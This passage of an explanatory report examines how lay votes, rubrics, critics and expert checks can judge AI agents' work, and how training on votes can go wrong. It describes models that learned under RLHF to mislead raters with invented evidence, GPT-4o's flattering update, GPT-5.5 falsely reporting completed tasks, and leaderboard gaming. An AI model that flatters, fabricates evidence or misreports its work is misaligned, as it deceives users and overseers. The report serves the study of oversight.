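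The method uses multiple-choice questions with *K* possible answers and one specialist per answer. For each question, the researcher picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer belongs to that person's field. A yes identifies the correct answer, and a no rules out one wrong answer. For the questions with a ruled-out answer, the researcher then calculates *q*, the share on which the AI chose a different answer.

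This share overstates the AI's accuracy, because a wrong answer often differs from the one that the specialist ruled out. If the AI is right, it never matches the ruled-out answer. If it is wrong, it matches with probability 1 / (*K* − 1), because the ruled-out answer is equally likely to be any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. For an AI with accuracy *A*:

1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging this gives the estimator:

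A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options, an AI that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A ruled-out answer carries less information than a correct one, so the researcher needs 1 + (*K* − 2) / *A* times as many for the same precision, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy, that is about four times as many. On a test of sorting Japanese companies' financial reports into 16 industries, where the AI was right about 22% of the time, it is about 65 times.

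Yin and colleagues tested the estimator on several benchmarks. On a set of medical abstracts, it estimated an AI's accuracy at 68.8% on average, compared with 70.4% when measured against correct answers. They also used ruled-out answers to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. However, no specialists took part. The researchers generated the ruled-out answers from the known correct ones, so the simulated specialists never made a mistake. If specialists wrongly ruled out the correct answer one time in twenty, the estimate for an AI with a true accuracy of 70% on four-option questions would fall to about 67%.

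This method suits crowds whose members know different things. If only one parent knows that a particular purifier gives off ozone, a majority would outvote them, but with this method that parent alone can rule the device out. The method depends on people ruling out only what they know to be wrong. If parents rejected devices because they disliked the look of them, the estimate would be meaningless.

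Open-ended work rarely comes with a fixed list of answers, only one of which is right. Yin and colleagues suggest that some of it can be converted into questions that do. When a large software system fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each part can say whether the fault lies there. Yin and colleagues accept that the method may not make sense for problems that can't be converted this way. Choosing between five purifiers is close to a multiple-choice question, although two might be equally good. "Write a clear recommendation" has endless possible answers, and ruling out one bad report reveals almost nothing about the next. The estimator also measures how often an AI is right across many questions, so the association can't use it to decide whether to trust the report it has.

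## Giving lay raters rubrics, tools and AI help

Aggregating votes can't reveal a defect that no rater noticed, so a developer can try to help raters notice more. Possible aids include a list of criteria, suggestions for research, a clearer view of what the agent did, or a critic that argues against the agent's work. But an aid can make raters faster or more confident without making them more accurate, and the added confidence does harm if it leads someone to trust a wrong verdict.

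### Scoring by rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria with points for each. For the purifier report, an engineer might write a rubric that gives points for covering running costs, addressing emissions and naming a single device. A parent using the rubric could then check whether the report addresses emissions without having to think of that issue themselves.

*JudgmentBench* tested rubrics with lawyers rather than lay raters. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged AI answers to 30 legal tasks, such as finding the clauses in a contract that a change of ownership would trigger. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers, which were meant to differ in six qualities, including depth, precision and willingness to take a position. Each lawyer scored the answers with an expert-written rubric on some tasks and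 compared them in pairs on others.

The lawyers' rubric scores put the better version ahead 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. The rubric also took longer, at a median of 4.7 minutes per answer compared with 1.9 minutes per comparison. Voting would widen the accuracy gap. A majority of 17 independent raters, about the number of comparisons for each pair of quality levels on each task, would be right about 93% of the time if each rater were 66.9% accurate, and 64% of the time if each were 54.2% accurate.

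The rubric did poorly partly because two answers of different quality earned the same points on a given criterion about three quarters of the time. "Covers running costs" gives equal credit to a purifier report that repeats the manufacturer's figure and one that calculates the cost for the school's own opening hours. To reward the second report more, the engineer would have had to foresee the difference. Other qualities, such as whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, don't belong to any single item. *JudgmentBench* suggests that experienced lawyers can recognise persuasive force and strategic judgment but can't list in advance what these qualities consist of.

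However, the lawyers may have done better at comparisons partly because they preferred long answers. Twelve of them judged 300 pairs again after the researchers replaced the weaker answer with one longer than the excellent answer. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps the excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, they would choose it 57% of the time at equal length. That is close to the rubric's 54.2%, although the two figures cover different sets of pairs, and the replacements may have differed in more than length.

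Lay raters might gain more from a rubric than lawyers do, because it would give them knowledge that lawyers already have. *JudgmentBench* can't show whether this happens.

Splitting a rubric into smaller parts has had mixed results with AI judges. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) gave AI graders either a whole rubric or one split into weighted subcriteria. When GPT-4.1 graded how far AI answers complied with harmful requests, its average error was 10% of the scale with the whole rubric and 24% with the split one. On school essays, splitting the rubric barely changed GPT-4.1's accuracy and made the other models less accurate.

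Biology answers were different because their rubrics listed specific points an answer should contain. Checking these points one at a time reduced the average error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, from 26% to 16%. It didn't help GPT-4.1, which could already handle the full list. If lay raters resemble the weaker model, a checklist could help them find missing facts, but it would be a poor substitute for judging the work as a whole.

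### Help with research

Raters can also question an AI about its answer or look up its claims. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods with people who knew little about the subject.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They first guessed alone and then questioned an OpenAI model, which they knew was usually but not always right. When the researchers tested the model beforehand, it answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

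Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its original answers. They gave the right answer to 72 (38%) of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, all of which copying would have missed. But the overall figures imply that they were right on only about 82% of the questions that the model had got right, so they also rejected some correct answers.

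In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

Half the participants had also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

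The second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers at least $17.50 per question to research 48 questions for about 20 minutes each. Everyone saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help.

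After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, so a parent who checks five purifier prices and finds them all correct may trust the whole report more, although the prices have nothing to do with ozone. The researchers offered later participants a $15 bonus for each right answer, but this didn't prevent the problem.

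Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The standard deviation of scores in this group was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 among people who had seen GPT-4's answers without the list. This suggests that seeing the answers moved people towards the same verdicts.

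If so, a crowd that has read the AI's explanation will share more of its mistakes, and adding raters will help little. A crowd that did its own research could reach better collective judgments even if its members were no more accurate on average. Recchia and colleagues didn't test this because they didn't combine people's votes. It would also be hard to have raters work without the AI's explanation in the purifier case, because the explanation is the work that the parents have to judge.

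An earlier study led by Samuel Bowman was more encouraging: people working with a model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people did worse when they talked to the model for more than one turn. This suggests that many people answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers on the rest. That strategy works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

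### Clearer views of the agent's work

Raters might do better if they could see what the agent had done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and records its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common error, which occurred six times, was estimating the youth price when the agent couldn't find it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the right answer. The record included screenshots and a description of every action, but participants found it long and repetitive.

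The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished work. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so these figures are only roughly comparable. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow without showing whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

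The third study put the checklist into a new interface, with links to the relevant screenshots and parts of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary record and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants made 35 correct judgments out of 48 with the ordinary record and 37 with the new interface. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply the following breakdown:

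| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching an error, out of 7 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

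The new interface helped people find errors about 40 seconds faster, but it didn't help them find more errors. With the ordinary record, people were noticeably less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a developer could have sent the hesitant approvals to an expert. That difference disappeared with the new interface. People missed only 11 errors in each condition, so chance may explain part of the change.

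The interface may have reassured people because it put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as met. The researchers added the ticks by hand and deliberately kept them even when the record was wrong. If the purifier agent had recorded checking the device's safety, the parents would have seen a tick next to "safe for classrooms". Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

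### Critics and debate

A separate critic can dispute the agent's claims instead of repeating them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with AI models in every role:

1. A proposer model answers a problem.
2. A critic reads the answer and declares whether it agrees.
3. Both argue for their positions in two rounds of statements.
4. A weaker model acts as judge. It reads the problem, the answer and the arguments, then decides whether the answer is correct.

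For comparison, some judges heard only from the proposer. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a computer could check. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges separately on right and wrong answers and averaged the two scores, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

Adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. The critic therefore helped judges catch more errors, which the new interface for Magentic-UI had not done.

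Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals changed few verdicts. On the programming tasks, a second model arguing independently for its own answer didn't provide the same benefit. A developer could therefore get most of the improvement from one independent critique, without a full debate.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked answers themselves less often. One judge had verified the answer in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Parents could easily do the same with a critic that sounded knowledgeable.

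A critic makes the judge's work easier, but the judge still has to decide whether the objection is right. Suppose a critic objects that the recommended purifier gives off ozone and links to the page with the measurements. A parent only needs to check the model number and the figure on that page, which is much easier than thinking of ozone unprompted. But if the proposer replies that the laboratory tested the purifier in a small sealed room, and that the level in a ventilated classroom would be safe, the parent again faces a question that requires an engineer's knowledge.

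Bowkis and colleagues make this objection to debate and similar methods, which break a hard judgment into smaller ones. These methods usually assume that a person can judge each part correctly, but experts will still disagree about some parts of a fuzzy task. Splitting the task helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far this is true of difficult research. The judge must also combine the parts. For example, three objections to the purifier that all rely on the same faulty measurement should count for no more than one.

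Elasky and colleagues avoided this difficulty by choosing problems with definite answers, and they say it's still unknown whether their results apply to fuzzy tasks. Results with AI judges may not apply to people either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a difference in people's favour. On questions that the model had got wrong, Recchia's participants did better after reading arguments for both answers, which also suggests that debate could help lay raters.

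### Expert standards for cheaper judges

Experts can also help by setting a standard once for cheaper judges to apply. Dev and colleagues compared how closely GPT-4.1 and a small group of non-experts matched expert scores when using the same expert-written rubrics. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with little or no university biology graded 48 biology answers.

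GPT-4.1's average error was smaller than the non-experts' by 3% of the scale on the essays and by 1.5% on the biology answers, though the biology difference could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 took less than a thousandth as much time and money.

Six people are too few to represent lay raters in general. Dev and colleagues also analyzed each person's scores separately, and averaging several people's scores would have reduced their random errors. Everybody used a rubric, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rubric helped the non-experts. Still, a developer has little reason to pay one lay rater to apply an expert's rubric when a language model does it at least as well for almost nothing.

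Expert verdicts can also help adjust an AI judge. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), the company Forum AI describes how it does this for AI answers about the news. It interviewed senior experts about how they judged such answers and turned their reasoning into written standards. Other experts then applied the standards to a set of examples, and the company revised its AI judge until the judge's verdicts matched those experts' verdicts as closely as possible.

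The judge did well on new examples at sorting cited sources into six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and at recognising state-controlled outlets. Goldfarb and colleagues then compared it with two judges that AI coding agents had built without expert help. Its chance-corrected agreement with experts about which sources were bad was 0.79 out of 1, against 0.03 and 0.30 for the other two.

This comparison was bound to favour the expert-guided judge, because the coding agents received a short task description and some examples but no expert standards or verdicts. They had to guess what the experts would count as a bad source. A fairer comparison would use a judge that had the written standards but was not adjusted to expert verdicts, which would show how much the adjustment adds. The expert-guided judge was also much weaker on the broader question of which answers had good sourcing overall,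 where its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.37.

Forum AI has a stake in the result. Its list of test categories includes "customer- or product-specific tasks", which suggests it sells or plans to sell such evaluations. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, and the same objection applies to Forum AI's test of its own judge. Goldfarb and colleagues also write that crowds fail at tasks that require specialist knowledge, but they didn't test a crowd.

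A small number of expert verdicts can correct lay votes too. Suppose that experts check a random sample of reports and find that lay raters approve 90% of sound reports and 60% of defective ones. If lay raters approve 81% of all reports, the share *s* that is sound follows from:

0.81 = 0.90 × s + 0.60 × (1 − s)

The corrected estimate is that 70% of the reports are sound, well below the 81% that the votes alone would suggest. But this estimate depends heavily on the sample. If the sample contained only 50 defective reports, the true approval rate for defective work could easily be 50% or 70% instead of 60%, which would put the share of sound reports at 78% or 55%. The correction also can't identify which of the approved reports are defective.

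If AI judges can apply expert standards so cheaply, lay raters are most useful for what they know that the judges don't. Only parents can show whether parents understand the purifier report, and a developer would learn more by asking them what the report recommends and why than by asking whether it is clear. People who live with the results can also report problems that no grader sees in the text, such as a purifier too noisy to leave on during lessons.

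Lay raters may also make different mistakes from AI judges. Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI systems with similar training tend to share errors, so an AI grader may overlook the same things as the AI that wrote the report. A human who is less accurate than the AI grader could therefore still improve the combined verdict. To test this, a developer could take pairs of reports that the AI grader scores equally and check whether experts tend to prefer the same ones as lay raters. If they don't, the lay votes add nothing to the grader's verdict on the qualities experts care about.

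## What happens when AI is trained on lay votes

A crowd's error rate is measured on a particular kind of work. Training an AI on the crowd's votes changes the work, because the AI learns to produce more of whatever the crowd tends to approve. A crowd that was usually right before the training may therefore be wrong about much of what the AI produces afterward.

### Why the remaining errors are the ones raters miss

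Suppose an agent writes 100 purifier reports. Sixty are sound, 30 have a defect that the parents notice, and ten have a defect that they miss. The parents judge 90 reports correctly and catch three quarters of the defects. If training then eliminates the kinds of report that the parents rejected and changes nothing else, the share of sound reports rises from 60% to 86%, but the parents catch none of the remaining defects.

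Training also makes high-scoring work more common, which can lower quality. Say that the parents' votes amount to a score that adds quality and polish together, and that the agent writes three kinds of report:

| Kind of report | Share of reports | Quality | Polish | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Thorough | 9% | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Bluff, with invented measurements | 1% | 2 | 12 | 14 |

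The score works well on the agent's usual output, because bluffs are rare. If two randomly chosen reports differ in quality, the better one has the higher score 89% of the time. But now let the developer generate a batch of reports and keep the one with the highest score:

| Reports in the batch | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner | Chance that the winner is a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
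| 1 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 1% |
| 10 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 10% |
| 20 | 11.9 | 7.2 | 18% |
| 100 | 13.3 | 4.6 | 63% |
| 500 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 99% |

Average quality peaks at a batch size of about 19 and then falls, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a bluff, and a bluff outscores everything else. Someone who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop increasing the batch size, no matter how many parents had voted.

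Repeated training can have the same effect with small batches. If the developer picks the best of ten reports and trains the agent to write like the winners, the share of bluffs rises from 1% to 10% after one round, 63% after two and over 99.9% after three. Quality improves in the first round, so a check at that point would look reassuring.

This collapse depends on the bluff. If quality and polish instead followed independent bell curves of equal width, the highest-scoring of 100 reports would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average in quality, compared with 2.5 if the score ignored polish. Polish would make selection less effective, but choosing from more reports would never lower quality on average. The danger therefore depends on whether some kind of bad work can win more approval than good work, and whether the AI produces it during training.

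Bowkis and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents that do safety research. They argue that training on human feedback optimises research to appear correct to human judges, and that continued training could make the remaining errors increasingly hard to spot. This can happen without the agents planning to deceive anyone. Human researchers also make mistakes and want approval, but training optimises an agent's work for approval much more directly. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that research by AI agents could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after people have reviewed it.

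In most fields, later experiments and real-world results eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues fear that in AI safety, acting on the first wrong answer could do serious damage before that happens. They don't think training directly on human feedback is enough for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. One alternative is to improve the feedback, for example with debate. Another is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill transfers to harder ones, but a developer who can't judge the harder tasks can't easily check whether it has.

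Their paper doesn't test its argument. They also accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, such as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported in 29% of samples that it had finished impossible coding tasks.

### An experiment in which approval rose and accuracy didn't

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on real raters. The researchers trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks with known answers, then compared how people judged the models' work before and after training.

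In the first task, a model read a passage of around 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the model separately with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

The second task was to write a program that solved a difficult problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest. This reward correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

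Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers about the passages. They could see the passage but had only three minutes for each question, far too little time to read it all. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Raters in both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

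| What the reward measured | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages: predicted judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages: predicted Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

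Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' accuracy barely changed. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. Raters hadn't become lazier, since they used their full three minutes on the passages both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

The trained models argued more consistently and gave more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test a rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained the models on true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than RLHF itself, therefore caused the problem.

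Raters made these judgments individually under a time limit, and nobody pooled them into votes. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing, so a majority vote could be wrong more often than a single rater. If every question were equally hard and raters judged independently, a majority of 15 would have been right 71% of the time before training and 25% after it. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true change could be smaller or larger. Raters with more time might also have done much better.

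### The missing story

The experiment had a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model had seen the passage during training. Each received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

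The model that wrote the arguments hadn't seen much of the passage either. The code cut the text to 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

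They then gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

It isn't clear how much each change contributed. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to learn, but the older model or its prompts must have contributed to the original pattern.

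Chandna and colleagues repeated only the Arena-vote setting, one of three, and had no human raters, so they didn't test whether people would have found the new model's remaining errors more convincing. They also didn't fix and rerun the programming task, in which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

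Wen and colleagues replied that they meant the reward model to lack information, because people with limited time can't check a long source either. They added that other developers also shorten texts to save computing power, and that they had never rewarded deception directly. The first point has some force, because a reward model trained on the votes of parents who didn't open any links would also learn from judgments made without seeing the evidence. But the original paper didn't mention the missing passages and described its method as standard practice. It's also hard to see why a developer would train a model on questions it usually couldn't answer.

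The human results still show that a model trained on a reward that can't detect errors may learn to produce errors that people miss, even with the source in front of them. They don't show that ordinary RLHF does this, or how often. In the purifier example, much may depend on whether the agent can open all fourteen links and so win the parents' approval honestly. If it can't, it can only sound as if it had done the research.

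### The ChatGPT update that test users liked

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval creates an incentive for models to mislead people, and they accept that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

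OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, so the clicks weren't the only cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a test without the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the clicks contributed.

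Even so, the case shows how a small bias in votes can matter. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, the more flattering of two answers won only about 53% of otherwise even comparisons. Approving one slightly flattering answer does a user little harm, but training on millions of such approvals can make a model flatter users habitually.

OpenAI's tests before the release partly shared this weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up clicks, their choices between answers and how they used the model. Those users seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, but none specifically measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

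Ordinary users may also have helped expose the problem. OpenAI says it monitored early use and feedback for two days after the release, and then found the model's behaviour unacceptable. People can notice over many conversations that a model praises everything, even if they were happy with each answer at the time.

### Llama 4 and private tests on Arena

Developers can also optimise for lay votes by choosing which version of a model to enter in a public ranking. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its announcement, which Willison reproduced, advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That score put it just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that testers soon found that this wasn't the version people could download. Arena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted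 in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and people who wanted a chat may really have preferred it. But its score was a poor guide to the model Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the contests so people could see what voters had liked.

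Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena in the month before the release. A developer could test many versions and publish only the one it chose. The paper argued that this inflates scores through both luck and better adaptation to Arena's voters.

Luck affects a model's score because each score is based on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores will still overstate the model's strength on average.

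The two sides disagree about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena points out that the size depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose themselves. Arena estimates that the bias is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as new votes come in.

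A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 Elo points. The highest-scoring of 50 equally strong models will score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, or about 14 points.

But a developer's private versions usually aren't equally strong. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of another model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If some of that gap reflects a real difference in appeal, the higher-scoring version will also do better in new votes. Arena says helping developers find their best models is a good thing, which is true if the most popular version is also the best. But a version that is only the most flattering will keep its lead in new votes too. Willison criticised Arena's first reply for ignoring the incentive to test dozens of versions and publish only the winner.

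Developers can also adapt to voters by training on Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. On 500 difficult requests collected from the site, their win rates against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

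These results suggest that training on Arena's data teaches a model to answer the kind of request made on Arena without making it more knowledgeable. That may be useful, since people make such requests. Arena objects that the win rates came from an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so they don't show how much the model would gain with real voters. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters models on Arena, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

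Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still allows developers to test several private versions of a model. Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. It removes the model if the public version differs from the one it tested.

### Audits, rankings and rewards

The same vote can be reliable in one use and unreliable in another, depending on how much competition for approval comes before or after it. The batches of purifier reports roughly illustrate the difference, though the middle row is only an analogy because a ranking compares whole models.

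| Use of the votes | What competes for approval | Size of batch | Chance that a bluff wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off audit | One finished piece of work | 1 | 1% |
| Public ranking | Dozens of versions of a model | 27 | 24% |
| Training reward | Thousands of outputs or more | 1,000 | Over 99.9% |

In a one-off audit, people vote on work the agent has already finished, and nobody uses the result to change the agent. The crowd's measured error rate should therefore still apply if the work resembles what the crowd judged in the test. The twenty parents' vote on the purifier report was such an audit. However, the agent's developer may already have trained it on votes from other people, who may share the parents' blind spots.

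An audit is also no longer a single test if the agent can resubmit a rejected report. Suppose a crowd rejects a defective report 90% of the time. If the agent changes the layout after each rejection, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of approval, the report has a 41% chance of being approved within five attempts. The parents' association should therefore ask what the agent changed before voting again.

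A public ranking lets developers optimize more for votes, because they can use the results to choose what to enter next. But they compare a limited number of versions and have other reasons to make a good product, so the ranking can remain informative about large differences between models while becoming less reliable about small ones, which depend more on how hard each developer has tried to please voters.

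The pressure is greatest when votes become a training reward, because the model produces huge numbers of outputs and each update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A reward model adds errors of its own, because it must predict votes on outputs unlike any in its training data. Developers usually combine several rewards and limit how far training can move the model, so the collapse in the purifier example isn't inevitable. OpenAI's main reward signal, for example, had apparently restrained flattery until the April update weakened that signal.

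### Fresh votes and held-out expert checks

Collecting new votes on the current model's work corrects for the luck involved in choosing the best of several noisy scores, and it exposes outputs that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. For example, if the purifier agent discovers that the reward model gives high scores to pages of repeated links, parents who see those pages will vote against them. But new votes can't correct errors that the voters share.

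To detect those errors, a developer can have experts judge a random sample of the model's work and keep their verdicts out of the training data. If lay approval rises during training while the experts' ratings stay flat or fall, the model is probably learning to please raters without doing better work. About 200 expert verdicts before training and 200 after would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share of sound reports from 80% to 70%. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% as reliably would take about 750 each time.

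The experts need to judge new work each time, because the lay raters' old error rates can be badly out of date. In the earlier example, lay raters approved 90% of sound reports and 60% of defective ones, and 70% of reports were sound. Suppose training makes the defects harder to see, so raters approve 80% of defective reports, and the share of sound reports falls to 60%. Overall approval rises from 81% to 86%. A developer who corrects this figure with the old error rates will conclude that 87% of reports are sound, rather than 60%.

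Expert checks are useful only if a bad result can stop a release. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or flattery, even when tests with users look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and add a test for flattery.

A check also gets weaker as developers use it to make decisions. A developer who keeps adjusting a model until it passes the expert review is selecting for work that those experts approve, including work with errors they miss. Using different experts and new tasks for the final check reduces this problem but won't reveal errors that experts in the field generally share.
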